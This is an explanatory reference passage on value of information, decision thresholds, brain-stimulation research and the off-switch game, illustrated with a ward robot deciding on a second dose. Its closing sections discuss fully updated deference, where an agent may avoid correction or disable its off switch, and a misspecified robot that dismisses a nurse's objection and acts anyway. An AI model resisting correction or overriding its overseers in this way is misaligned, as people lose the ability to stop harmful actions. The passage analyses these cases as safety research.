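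By this measure, learning a fact is worth nothing if it doesn't change the best action, even if the fact is bad news. In a task about blending sweets, the true price of glucose syrup cut the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but didn't change the best blend, so no planner could have avoided the loss by asking about it. The true price of maltose did change the best blend, so it was worth asking about.

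Many of the facts that mattered had a "twin", a fact of the same form about another object that left the best plan unchanged. In one task, vehicle 1 had to be back by 10:00, which affected the routes, and vehicle 2 had to be back by 10:40, which did not. The three models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the twins. The strongest, GPT-6.1 Sol, asked roughly 11 questions per task on one set of larger problems but learned only 37% of the facts that mattered. Across all the tasks, 58% of its first plans could not be carried out. On a scale where 0 is a perfect plan and 1 is a plan that fails outright, its average score was 0.60, compared with 0.03 when it had all the facts from the start. It could plan well when it had the facts, so most of the loss came from the facts it had not found out.

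### Asking people what they meant

An assistant given an ambiguous request can act on its best guess or ask a clarifying question. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues designed a method, REVOIR, that chooses between the two by estimating the value of information. In their question-answering tests, a language model lists five things the user might have meant and weights each by how well it fits the conversation so far. It then drafts several questions. For each question, it simulates the user's reply under every interpretation, revises the weights, and estimates how good its eventual answer would be. It then subtracts a penalty for the words the user would have to read and write. The assistant asks the highest-scoring question only if that score is higher than the estimated value of answering immediately.

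A common alternative is to ask the question whose answer would reduce uncertainty most. On the ward, any of eight nurses might have given the first dose. Learning which nurse gave it would provide three bits of information, while learning whether it was given at six or nine would provide only one. A robot that maximised information would ask about the nurse, although the answer couldn't change its decision.

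Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared the two approaches on CondAmbigQA, a collection of ambiguous questions such as who played a part in a film that has several versions. Another language model played the user, and a judging model scored the final answers from 0 to 1. With a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, REVOIR scored 0.551 after an average of 4.4 questions. The version that maximised information scored at most 0.540, with an average of 5.3 questions, and at other settings it asked as many as nine without improving. These differences are small, but there was little room for improvement. Answering without asking any questions scored 0.495, and a model given the correct answer to reword scored 0.619. Another method, which took a vote among 20 attempts at each step, scored 0.564, but the model processed and generated about four times as much text in total as with REVOIR.

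The result is clearer when the user can correct mistakes. In a second version of the test, the user could reject an answer and explain what was wrong with it. At the same setting as before, REVOIR halved its questions to 2.2 and received 1.3 corrections, for 3.5 interruptions in total. A method that asked until its uncertainty fell below a fixed level went from 3.9 interruptions to 11.9, because it could not account for the fact that a correction might burden the user less than another question. REVOIR's reduction in interruptions depended on the setting, and under the tightest word limit they rose slightly, from 1.9 to 2.2.

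Relying on corrections works only if people notice errors. When the researchers showed volunteers some of the conversations, they agreed with only 8 of the simulated user's 18 rejections. In six cases the answer looked satisfactory but conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant, so a real user might well have accepted it.

The second test, ADAPT, involved preparing meals in a simulated kitchen for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. With no examples of other users to learn from, REVOIR satisfied about half of the preferences, roughly the same as an assistant that always asked, but it asked an eleventh as many questions. With examples, it satisfied 56% of new users' preferences, while a model trained specifically to ask in this setting satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Both tests used simulated users, who are more patient than most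 people.

### When one answer does not settle it

The EVPI is an upper limit on what an answer is worth, and most answers are worth less because few sources are perfect. Suppose the robot can't find the chart and relies instead on a nurse's memory, which is right 80% of the time. If the nurse says "six", the average value of the dose rises to 5.2 and the robot gives it. If the nurse says "nine", the value falls to −3.2 and the robot withholds it. Asking now leads to an average of 0.5 × 5.2 = 2.6, so the answer is worth 1.6 instead of 3. If the nurse is right between 50% and about 57% of the time, the answer is worth nothing, because the robot would give the dose whatever the nurse said. The errors people make when agents consult them also raise problems that this calculation leaves out.

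However, weak evidence can be useful in combination. Suppose a breathing sensor indicates the right time in only 55% of readings, and the errors are independent. One reading can't change the robot's choice, so its value is zero. But if two readings in a row indicate nine o'clock, the average value of the dose falls to about −0.4 and the robot withholds it. The pair is worth about 0.1, but a robot that calculated the value of one reading at a time would never take the first.

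Krueger and colleagues identify this as the reason that one-step calculations make agents stop paying for feedback too early. One more observation usually doesn't change which action looks best. Their remedy, the *mind-changing cost heuristic*, estimates how many observations in a row it would take to bring the second-best action level with the best. The agent pays if

c × m < α × R

where c is the fee, m is that number of observations, R is the loss the agent expects if it commits now to its current favourite for all remaining rounds, and α is a constant that the designer sets. In their experiments the heuristic never quite beat the best alternative at any particular fee, but it coped better with different fees. They describe their results as preliminary, and in one environment with a high fee an agent that never paid did remarkably well.

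The value of learning a fact can also depend on what else the planner knows. One of Tang and colleagues' tasks had a rule that no passenger may ride for longer than 25 minutes. Learning the rule was worth nothing to a planner that knew only the official records, because the same plan was best with or without it. But a planner that knew all the other hidden facts could lose 14% of the best result by not knowing the rule. By contrast, learning the return time of vehicle 1 was worth 35% to a planner that knew only the records, but less than 1% to one that knew the rest. Tang and colleagues therefore calculate each fact's value for both kinds of planner. A planner that valued its questions one at a time could dismiss the ride limit at the start and never reconsider it.

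An agent could in principle consider every sequence of questions and answers before asking the first, but the number of sequences makes this difficult. For a choice between just two actions over 1,000 rounds, the exact method that Krueger and colleagues describe must handle on the order of a trillion possible states of knowledge. *Bayesian Sparse Sampling for On-line Reward Optimization* simulates only a limited number of promising sequences, which improves on the one-step method of Dearden and colleagues. REVOIR also looks only one step ahead, which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues list among its main limitations.

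All of these calculations use the agent's own beliefs. If ten networks trained on no data from patients with failing kidneys all rate the dose close to +8, the calculated value of a check is close to zero, however wrong those ratings are. Looking further ahead doesn't help, because the simulated answers come from the same beliefs.

### What waiting costs and what it keeps open

Sometimes an agent can learn by waiting. Suppose the patient's condition will show within twenty minutes whether the first dose was given at six or at nine, and we subtract 1 for twenty minutes of pain. Waiting is then worth 4 − 1 = 3, compared with 1 for acting now. The discount factor also reduces the value of waiting. If twenty minutes are 20 steps and γ is 0.99, the 4 falls to 3.3 before we subtract 1 for the pain. If γ is 0.9, it falls to 0.5, and the robot gives the dose at once. A designer who chose γ to make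 training easier may not have meant it to determine whether the robot waits.

Gathering information can also cause harm that appears only later. A robot that wakes a patient to measure their breathing may not see the effect until the patient is exhausted the next day. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) addresses such measurements, whereas some earlier work assumed a fixed penalty that the agent sees immediately.

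Wang, Vladimirsky and Bizyaeva (2026), in *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty*, analyse how long an agent should wait. Their agent chooses between a reward of known size and one of unknown size, and has to travel to whichever it picks. It receives noisy readings of the unknown reward at set times and pays for both delay and effort. After j readings, one more can improve the expected reward by at most

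σ / √(2πj(j + 1))

where σ is the typical error of a reading. The gain reaches this maximum when the two rewards appear equal, because that is when a reading is most likely to change the choice. But the maximum is proportional to σ. The agent starts with a single reading, so σ also measures how much it has left to learn. If σ is tiny, a tie is worth almost nothing to resolve, as in Fredkin's paradox.

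The most that another reading can add also shrinks as readings accumulate, while each new one causes the same delay. Under certain conditions, including a limit on the penalty for travel, the agent can therefore provably ignore every reading after some fixed number. In the paper's example, σ is 0.5 and each wait carries a penalty of 0.05. A second reading could add up to 0.14, but a ninth could add only about 0.02, and the agent can ignore every reading after the eighth. An agent may stop well before that if its estimate for one reward moves clearly above the others, and a decision threshold is one way to implement this.

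In simulations, Wang and colleagues found that agents delayed most often when the difference between the rewards was small compared with the noise and waiting carried little penalty. Some agents stayed between the two rewards to keep both within reach, even though they could have got to the one they currently rated higher before the next reading. When readings were more accurate closer to the unknown reward, some agents moved towards it while still rating the other higher.

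Keeping options open is most valuable before an action that can't be undone, such as giving the dose. In the twenty-minute example, waiting is therefore worthwhile if the lost time and extra pain amount to no more than 3. Now suppose the ward has an antidote that limits the total harm to −1 instead of −6 if the first dose was given at nine. Acting now is then worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × (−1) = 3.5, and waiting can improve on that by at most 0.5, before subtracting the harm from the delay. If the delay does 1 unit of harm, the robot should give the dose and watch the patient. REVOIR asked fewer questions for a similar reason when users could correct its answers.

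Waiting can also close off options. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the patient will leave for surgery within the twenty minutes, and the robot can't give the dose once the patient has left. Waiting is then worth only 0.4 × 4 − 1 = 0.6, less than the 1 the robot gets by acting now, even without an antidote.

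## How can an agent wait until the evidence favours one action?

An agent that takes one reading after another needs a rule for when to stop. It could calculate the value of each further reading, but a simpler method is *evidence accumulation*, in which the agent keeps a running total of the evidence for each action and acts only when one total leads the others by a required amount, called the decision threshold.

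Suppose the ward robot can't find the chart but has a breathing monitor. Each reading points to a first dose at six o'clock or at nine, and 70% of readings point to the right time. A reading for six adds one to the total for giving the second dose, and a reading for nine adds one to the total for withholding it. The two times start out equally likely. Each reading for six multiplies the odds on six by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, and each reading for nine divides them by the same amount, so opposite readings cancel out. With a net lead of n readings for six, the probability of six is

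P(six) = (7/3)ⁿ / (1 + (7/3)ⁿ)

| Lead required | Confidence on reaching it | Average number of readings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 1 |
| 2 | 84% | 3.4 |
| 3 | 93% | 6.4 |
| 4 | 97% | 9.3 |

A robot that has to be 90% sure needs a lead of three readings, and one that has to be 95% sure needs four. Only the lead matters, so ten readings against seven are as good as three against none. Raising the required lead from three to four takes about three more readings on average and cuts the error rate from 7% to 3%.

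These figures assume that the robot knows how reliable the monitor is and that the monitor's errors are independent. If a loose sensor repeats the same mistake every time, four readings for six are no better than one, and the robot should be 70% confident rather than 97%. If the monitor is broken and points to six or nine at random, one side will still get four ahead eventually, after 16 readings on average, and the robot will act with 97% confidence even though the readings provide no evidence.

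### An accumulator for reinforcement learning

Agarwal and colleagues built an accumulator into a reinforcement learning agent in 2018, as a remedy for the bias towards acting that they had criticised. It replaces the part of the network that normally outputs an action. At each step, the agent

1. turns its latest observation into a number for each action, the new evidence for that action;
2. adds these numbers to the running totals, ν;
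3. converts the totals into preferences that sum to 1, using ρᵢ = exp(νᵢ) / Σ exp(νⱼ);
4. takes action i if ρᵢ is above the threshold τ, and otherwise observes again.

If several actions have high totals, they split the preference, so none crosses a high threshold. The agent therefore delays acting when its value estimates conflict, without a separate rule for detecting the conflict.

The test was a guessing game. The environment picks a digit from 0 to 9 and shows the agent one digit per step. With no noise, the digit shown is always the right one, and with 60% noise it is wrong 60% of the time. A correct guess on the first step earns 30 points, and each step of waiting reduces this by 1. A wrong guess loses 30 points, as does failing to guess within 30 steps. The rival agent was a recurrent network, which has a memory of earlier inputs, and its actions included a No-Op. The table gives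 average scores after 50,000 rounds of training. The last column gives the expected score from guessing the first digit shown.

| Noise | Best fixed threshold | Learned threshold | Learned threshold and evidence | Recurrent network with No-Op | Guessing the first digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 30 | 29.7 | 30 | 30 |
| 20% | 27.6 | 27.6 | 25.7 | 26.9 | 18 |
| 40% | 25 | 24.9 | 22.2 | 7.5 | 6 |
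| 60% | 18.4 | 17.4 | 12.5 | −23 | −6 |
| 80% | −8.2 | −13.7 | −25.2 | −30 | −18 |

The fairest comparison is between the recurrent network and the accumulator that learned what to count as evidence, because both received the digits in binary code and had to learn to interpret them. The agent that learned only a threshold received the digits in a form it could count directly.

Agarwal and colleagues think the recurrent network failed because waiting requires it to choose the No-Op perhaps ten times in a row and then suddenly guess, even though the latest digit may look like the earlier ones. This may be part of the explanation, but at 60% and 80% noise the network did worse than guessing the first digit, which involves no waiting. Its training seems to have failed more generally, so the result is weak evidence that agents can't learn to use a No-Op. At 80% noise, the accumulator that learned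 its own evidence also did worse than guessing the first digit.

The preferences in step 3 look like probabilities but aren't calibrated. When the evidence is a simple count, the first digit shown gets a preference of e/(e + 9) = 0.23, whether such readings are right 80% of the time or 20%. So the agent has to learn a different threshold for each level of noise, and reaching a threshold of 0.9 doesn't mean the agent is 90% sure.

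The game is also easier than monitoring a hospital patient's breathing, which can change, because the right digit stays the same throughout a round. An accumulator that never discards old readings would keep counting them after they stopped being relevant. Agarwal and colleagues planned to test tasks with changing situations next, and then Atari games.

### Raising the threshold when options compete

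The accumulator was modelled on the basal ganglia, a group of deep brain structures that help select actions. The neuroscientist Michael Frank and colleagues propose that one of these structures, the subthalamic nucleus, raises the decision threshold when several responses compete. In their model, as Jahanshahi (2013) explains in *Effects of deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus*, areas at the front of the brain have a fast, direct connection to the nucleus. During a conflict, the nucleus sends a temporary "no go" signal, which gives evidence time to build up before the person responds. "Conflict" in this research often means that two options have similar learned values, which is narrower than its meaning elsewhere in this reference.

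Slower choices alone don't show that a threshold has risen. The standard tool for separating the possible causes is the *drift-diffusion model*, a continuous version of the robot's count. The evidence moves up and down at random but drifts at an average rate v towards the better option, and the person responds when it reaches either of two bounds a distance a apart. Pedersen and Frank (2020), in *Simultaneous Hierarchical Bayesian Parameter Estimation for Reinforcement Learning and Drift Diffusion Models*, connect this to learned values by setting

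v = k × (Q(A) − Q(B))

where k is a constant fitted to each person. After each outcome, the value of the chosen option moves a fraction of the way towards the reward received. Options with similar values therefore produce a slow drift.

If the evidence starts halfway between the bounds and the noise has a standard size of 1, the chance of choosing the better option is 1/(1 + exp(−av)) and the average time is (a/2v) × tanh(av/2). With the threshold a fixed at 2, reducing the drift v from 1 to 0.2 lengthens the average choice from 0.76 to 0.99 seconds and lowers accuracy from 88% to 60%. Doubling a to 4 then raises accuracy to 69% but lengthens the average choice to 3.8 seconds.

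Waiting longer gains little if the two options really are almost equally good, as in Fredkin's paradox. An engineer who copied the brain's supposed rule would therefore want it to take into account how much the agent could lose by choosing wrongly, as well as how close the options are.

### Evidence from brain stimulation

Much of the evidence for Frank's model comes from people with Parkinson's disease. Surgeons treat some of them by implanting electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus. Electrical pulses from the electrodes ease the symptoms and disrupt the nucleus's normal activity, so researchers can compare the same person's choices with the stimulation on and off.

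In *Hold your horses* (2007), Frank and colleagues had people choose between options whose chances of reward they had learned. Some pairs were easy to tell apart and others were close, such as 80% against 70%. Healthy people, Parkinson's patients without electrodes and patients with their deep brain stimulation off all took longer over the close pairs. With the stimulation on, patients chose faster on close pairs than on easy ones, whether or not they were on medication. A constant decision threshold doesn't explain this, because evidence builds more slowly for close pairs, which should still have delayed the patients' choices.

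Jahanshahi describes a 2011 follow-up by Cavanagh and colleagues, which tested 17 patients on and off stimulation while recording electrical activity from the scalp. More slow-wave activity over the front of the brain normally went with a higher threshold on close choices, but under stimulation it went with a lower one.

Switching off a patient's stimulation also brings back tremor and slowness, which could affect the results. *Mechanisms Underlying Decision-Making as Revealed by Deep-Brain Stimulation* reduced this problem by using short bursts, so that each session included trials with and without stimulation at any given moment. Patients judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. Herz, Frank and colleagues (2024) report in *Subthalamic control of impulsive actions* that the bursts stopped patients from slowing down on hard trials only if they came 400 to 500 milliseconds after the dots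 appeared. In a later experiment where patients were told to be fast or accurate, the sensitive period was around the moment the dots appeared. The nucleus therefore seems to affect the threshold briefly, at a time that depends on the task.

Pedersen and Frank looked for the same mechanism in healthy people by reanalysing an earlier brain-imaging study. They estimated a 98% probability that thresholds rose with activity in the subthalamic nucleus, and the effect was stronger when learned values were close and slow-wave activity was high. However, the claim about conflict depends on trials where values were close, and on those trials their model predicted worse choices than people made.

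Other experiments have found no effect. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Subthalamic Nucleus Does Not Affect the Decrease* (Leimbach, Georgiev and colleagues, 2018) used a task very like the robot's. Thirteen patients watched as many pictures as they liked of a mouse facing left or right, then predicted which way it would run. Each picture had a 70% chance of showing the correct direction. Stimulation made no significant difference to patients' speed, their accuracy or how their thresholds changed during a trial. *In Parkinson's disease dopaminergic medication and deep brain stimulation* tested 20 patients on the beads task, in which people draw beads until they are ready to say which jar the beads came from. Neither stimulation nor medication changed how much evidence patients gathered, although the two together made them worse at holding back movements.

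These tasks were slower than Frank's, and Leimbach and colleagues suggest that the nucleus matters mainly for fast choices under conflict, time pressure or the prospect of reward. But results are mixed even under high conflict. *Impulsivity and Compulsivity After Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* reviewed four studies of high-conflict choices, with 65 patients in total. It concluded that stimulation weakens impulse control under conflict, although only two of the four studies found a significant effect.

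Hasty choices also differ from risky ones. Up to about a quarter of medicated Parkinson's patients develop problems such as compulsive gambling or shopping. Herz and colleagues report that these problems mostly improve after surgery, presumably because patients need less medication. If stimulation made people reckless in general, the problems should become more common. Lowering a threshold shortens deliberation without necessarily changing how a person weighs gains against losses. Likewise, the robot could wait for a lead of four and still give too little weight to the harm from an overdose.

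Branam, Gold and Ding (2024), in *The subthalamic nucleus contributes causally to perceptual decision-making in monkeys*, avoided the complications of Parkinson's disease by studying two healthy monkeys, which judged the direction of moving dots. They found three groups among 203 neurons in the subthalamic nucleus. One group became active early, whatever the choice or its difficulty, and then faded, which fitted the theory that the nucleus acts as a temporary brake. The other two fitted rival theories, in which the nucleus calibrates the evidence or helps the basal ganglia adjust the threshold. The three groups were mixed together, so stimulation through an electrode would usually affect more than one of them.

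When Branam and colleagues stimulated 54 sites in the nucleus, the monkeys generally responded faster and their choices depended less on the strength of the evidence. Stimulation raised the height of the threshold at some sites and lowered it at others, with no overall tendency, but it tended to make the threshold fall more quickly during a trial. It also changed how strongly evidence counted and how long the monkeys took to see the dots and move their eyes. There is therefore good evidence that the nucleus influences the threshold, among other effects. The claim that it raises the threshold because values compete is less secure.

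### When waiting turns into paralysis

The main objection to thresholds is that an agent may never reach one. *The Irrational Machine* (Howard, 2025) describes ways that route-planning robots can get stuck and illustrates them with small grid worlds. In "paralysis", a robot has two routes of nearly equal length, and its planner adds a small penalty for starting to move. Every time it replans, waiting one more step looks slightly better than setting off, so it stays put. In "hypervigilance", two routes differ by less than 2%, and the robot has a rule to pause and re-evaluate when options are that close. Small changes in its sensor readings keep the routes within 2% of each other, so it pauses repeatedly. In a third case the robot does move, but rounding errors keep changing which option looks better, so its first step keeps changing direction.

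An accumulator that does nothing by default is open to the same objection. The ward robot will usually reach its threshold if the missing fact is the time of the first dose. But no reading should move the totals if half of all patients react badly and nothing predicts which ones, or if the dose will certainly bring both relief and grogginess. In either case, a robot that interpreted its evidence correctly would wait for ever if it had a fixed threshold and no time limit.

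Howard suggests several simple remedies. A robot can commit to a route for a few steps before it replans, or switch only if the new route is better by some margin. With a margin of 5%, it would ignore the 2% differences that kept it standing still. Software can also detect paralysis by checking for many rounds of planning without movement. These remedies suit a robot choosing between corridors, where a poor start is easy to correct, but the ward robot can't undo a dose it has given. Howard also warns that such fixes leave deeper faults in place. For example, a robot that has learned to overestimate the danger of some area may keep taking long detours even when a safe, short route is visible.

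Another remedy is to penalise waiting. In Howard's paralysis case, moving carries a penalty and standing still doesn't, so a large enough penalty for each idle step would make moving the better option. The guessing game also penalised waiting, and it had a deadline that made never guessing as bad as guessing wrongly. The agents therefore had a reason to learn when to stop waiting, and the test doesn't show how an accumulator would behave without such a reason.

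### Thresholds that fall with time

A threshold can also fall as the agent waits, so that a small lead is eventually enough. One reason to lower it is that a long tie is evidence that the readings are uninformative. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the robot's monitor is broken and gives random readings. After ten readings split five against five, the chance that the monitor works has fallen from 50% to 29%. After twenty readings split ten against ten, it is 15%. Further readings are then less likely to help, so the robot has less reason to wait for a large lead.

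A deadline has a similar effect even if the robot knows that the monitor works. Suppose each reading delays relief by an amount worth 0.1, and the second dose is again worth +8 if the first was at six and −6 if it was at nine. Working backwards from the deadline gives the best threshold for giving the dose:

| Readings still available | Lead needed to give the dose |
|---|---|
| 4 or more | 3 |
| 2 or 3 | 2 |
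| 1 | 1 |
| None | 0 |

With one reading left and a lead of one, the worst possible result is a tie. The robot would still give the dose after a tie, because it would be worth +1 on average, so the robot gains nothing by waiting. Without a deadline, the threshold would stay at three. A constant threshold is the best policy when the reliability of the readings and the penalty for each one are known and fixed.

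Researchers disagree about whether human thresholds fall during a decision. Leimbach and colleagues note that models with falling thresholds fit some data better, including data from people facing a deadline, but that large comparisons of classic experiments favoured constant thresholds. They could measure thresholds more directly in their own task because they knew exactly which pictures each person had seen. One patient responded at roughly the same lead however long the trial had lasted. Another accepted smaller leads as time passed, and a third chose after two to four pictures almost regardless of what they showed. Thresholds fell less steeply when the pictures came faster, possibly because remembering the evidence between pictures takes effort.

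How far a threshold should fall depends on how much harm a mistake would do. The robot can give the dose on a tie at the deadline only because the average value is still +1. If an overdose were worth −60 instead of −6, the dose would have an average value of about −2.6 with a lead of two and about +3 with a lead of three. The robot would then need a lead of at least three however little time remained, and should withhold the dose if time ran out before it had one.

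## When should an agent let a person decide?

A ward robot that can't find enough evidence by itself can page the nurse and hand over the decision. Much of the theory about when it should do so comes from a game with one robot and one person.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe a robot whose aim is to maximise a person's utility without being sure what that utility is. The person knows, but can't write it down precisely enough to program it. The robot is considering an action a, worth U to the person, and moves first. It can

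- do a straight away, which gives the person no chance to object and has a value of U;
- tell the person that it plans to do a, and wait. The person then lets it go ahead, for U, or switches it off, for 0;
- switch itself off, for 0.

On the ward, a is the second dose, switching off means withholding it, and waiting means paging the nurse.

Suppose the person is rational, and so lets the robot go ahead if U is zero or more and stops it if U is negative. Waiting then produces U or 0, whichever is larger. Acting immediately always produces U, and switching off always produces 0. Waiting is at least as good as either of them for every possible U, so it must be at least as good on average, whatever the robot believes. Its advantage over the better of the other two is

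Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0)}

The first term is the gain from waiting instead of switching off, because good actions go ahead. The second is the gain from waiting instead of acting, because the person stops bad actions. For the second dose the terms are 0.5 × 8 = 4 and 0.5 × 6 = 3, so paging a perfect nurse adds 3. Reading the chart added the same amount, since the nurse's decision gives the robot the same information. The advantage is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if it is 99% sure the action is good.

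Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with the usual practice of replacing an uncertain reward with its average, which turns +8 or −6 into a certain +1. This is harmless if the agent can never learn more about the reward. But an agent can learn more from a person who can object, and one that works only with the average has no reason to do so.

The argument also requires the person's choice to depend on U. If a power cut stopped the robot half the time regardless of whether the dose was safe, waiting would be worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is less than the value of acting.

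### Allowing for human error

Nurses make mistakes. Suppose the nurse picks the worse option with probability e. A patient who should have the dose then gets it with probability 1 − e, and a patient who shouldn't gets it with probability e. Handing over is worth

0.5 × 8 × (1 − e) + 0.5 × (−6) × e = 4 − 7e

Acting alone is worth 1, so the robot should hand over the decision if the nurse's error rate, e, is below 3/7, or about 43%. The nurse doesn't have to be very good, because a robot that gives the dose at even odds would itself be wrong half the time. But if the nurse is unreliable, handing over is worse than asking, because the robot can ignore an answer. If the nurse is right only half the time, a robot that asks can still get 1, while a robot that hands over gets 0.5.

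If the page also uses c worth of the nurse's time, the robot should hand over when

e < (3 − c) / 7

When c is 1, the highest acceptable error rate falls to 29%. When c is 3 or more, even a nurse who makes no errors isn't worth paging.

A single error rate ignores the fact that people tend to be more careful when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a person who lets the action go ahead with probability

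π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

A person with β close to 0 never errs, and one with a very large β might as well toss a coin. With β at 4, the nurse would refuse a dose worth +8 about 12% of the time and allow one worth −6 about 18% of the time, so handing over would be worth about 3.0. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of waiting is

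Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π′(U) is how steeply the person's chance of agreeing rises with U, and a correction is when the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because corrections depend on U, and the second is what it would expect to lose if they didn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car is fairly sure what it should do, and the toddler's choices are little evidence of whether it is driving well, so it shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

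*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) removed the assumptions about normal distributions and the shape of the error curve. It represents an unreliable person as a rational one who, with some probability, wants the exact opposite of what is good for them. The robot then needs only five numbers, whatever the details of its beliefs: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the person's reliability in each case.

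On the ward, it matters which kind of mistake the nurse makes. If the nurse refuses a good dose with probability x and allows a harmful one with probability y, handing over the decision is worth 4(1 − x) − 3y. A nurse who approves every request has x = 0 and y = 1, so handing over is worth 1. The robot gets the same value by acting alone, so paging this nurse gains nothing and takes up the nurse's time. A nurse who refuses every request has x = 1 and y = 0, so handing over is worth 0. Both nurses are wrong half the time, so a robot that recorded only the overall error rate couldn't tell them apart.

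### What the robot learns beforehand

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object that a person who minimises their own utility is counterintuitive, and that the robot in the 2017 model never learns what the person wants. The first objection doesn't affect the arithmetic, because with only two options every mistake means choosing the worse one. The second is more serious, because a robot that has worked with a nurse for a year should have learned something from the nurse's choices.

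Their alternative is a *signalling game*, in which one player has private information and sends the other a message. The message here is a set of choices, such as which of two risottos the person prefers when the recipes differ in how much butter they use. The robot uses these choices to estimate the person's utility function, along with how uncertain the estimate is. It then has a new option to compare with the status quo. It can carry out the new option, do nothing or leave the decision to the person, whose judgements contain random errors. Benavoli and colleagues prove four results about leaving it to the person:

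| | Robot certain of the person's utility | Robot uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Person never errs | As good as the robot's own best choice | Always optimal |
| Person sometimes errs | Never optimal | Optimal if the person's knowledge outweighs their errors |

Similarly, if the person can't distinguish options of nearly equal value, a robot that is certain of the person's utility has a reason to choose between them itself.

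Adding a penalty for each message changes the top left cell. A robot that is already certain then never defers, even to a perfect person, because it would incur the penalty for an answer it already has. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who value being in charge shouldn't penalise the robot for contacting them. That goes too far for a busy ward, where answering pages takes time away from other patients. The penalty should reflect the value of the nurse's time, which may be small but isn't zero.

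Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned from 30 noisy choices. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the person's utility never handed over the decision, as the proof implies. Three others tracked their uncertainty, using methods that ranged from crude to nearly exact, and made broadly similar decisions to one another. This is encouraging for engineers, because the exact calculation is rarely practical. However, the simulated people had utility functions of the general kind the robot's model assumed, and Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that real people and robots are unlikely to share such assumptions.

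In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) also consider which option the robot should propose. One strategy, which they call "corporate", is to propose whatever the person is most likely to accept. If the person never errs and the robot knows what they want, they will accept anything even slightly better than the status quo, so they may have to approve many small improvements before reaching the best option. Benavoli et al. point out that companies which charge for language models by usage earn more from frequent interaction. Under this strategy the person makes every decision, but the robot chooses which options to offer. The paper also shows that people forced to choose between options they can't rank will look error-prone to the robot, which weakens its reason to defer to them.

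### When the agent becomes confident

The robot has less reason to hand the decision to a person as it becomes more certain of the answer. The table shows this for the second dose, without counting the nurse's time.

| Probability of six o'clock | Value of acting alone | Value of paging a perfect nurse | Highest error rate at which paging pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 4.00 | 43% |
| 70% | 3.80 | 5.60 | 24% |
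| 90% | 6.60 | 7.20 | 8% |
| 99% | 7.86 | 7.92 | 0.8% |

A robot that is 99% sure of a decision should page a nurse only if the nurse is wrong less than once in a hundred decisions. This is reasonable if the robot really is right 99% of the time, because a nurse who errs more often would mostly be overruling good decisions.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested whether designers should make a robot less certain so that it defers more. They used a version of the game in which the robot first receives a noisy indication of what the person wants. The person did best when the robot's uncertainty matched what its evidence justified. Extra uncertainty gave the robot a stronger incentive to wait but made it less useful, because a robot that doubts everything can't work out which action to propose. The loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

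Overconfidence is more dangerous. If the robot's networks all overrate the dose for the patient with failing kidneys, the robot will estimate that paging a nurse who makes even occasional mistakes does harm. It then gives the dose without paging, although the nurse might have known about the kidneys.

### Fully updated deference

Even a well-calibrated robot may have a better option than handing over the decision. Suppose the nurses err 10% of the time, so handing over is worth 3.3. If the robot could watch them for a month and learn to make the same decisions with a 5% error rate, deciding for itself would be worth 3.65, and it would stop paging them.

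AI safety researchers call the general form of this objection the problem of *fully updated deference*. An agent that defers because it is uncertain about people's values also has a reason to learn those values by observation. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer. If it foresees this, it may have a reason to avoid correction in the meantime, because correction could prevent it from acting on what it later learns. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. In their game, the robot can learn about U only from the person's decision, and they note that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself.

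Any uncertainty that remains after all this learning gives the agent no reason to defer. If no possible observation could reveal whether the dose is worth +8 or −6, the agent will average the two and act on +1. Designers could try to stop the agent from learning people's values by making their behaviour uninformative, but this would also remove its only reason to defer, which is that people's decisions are informative. If a nurse's refusal is unrelated to whether the dose is good, it is no more useful to the agent than the power cut.

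Defenders of the approach reply that an agent that has learned what people want, and is better at achieving it, does no harm when it stops deferring. In the usual illustration, the agent considers three possible goals, and it goes wrong because its designers left out people's real one. Defenders argue that this is a separate mistake. If the agent had given the real goal some probability and learned properly, the evidence would have led it to that goal.

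This reply is correct if the designers described human values correctly, but the critics wanted deference to be a safeguard in case they hadn't. Other defenders make the more practical argument that an agent may remain uncertain long enough for researchers to improve their models of how people's choices reflect their values. Uncertainty would then be useful in the meantime, though it still wouldn't protect against a mistake that the agent's model prevents it from discovering.

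### When the model leaves out the truth

Suppose the ward robot's designers allowed for only two values of the second dose, +8 and +2, but the true value is −6. The robot rates the dose at +5 and believes the nurse makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, so it values paging the nurse at +4.5 and gives the dose without doing so. If the nurse walks in and objects, the robot has to treat the objection as a mistake, because giving the dose is right under both values it considers.

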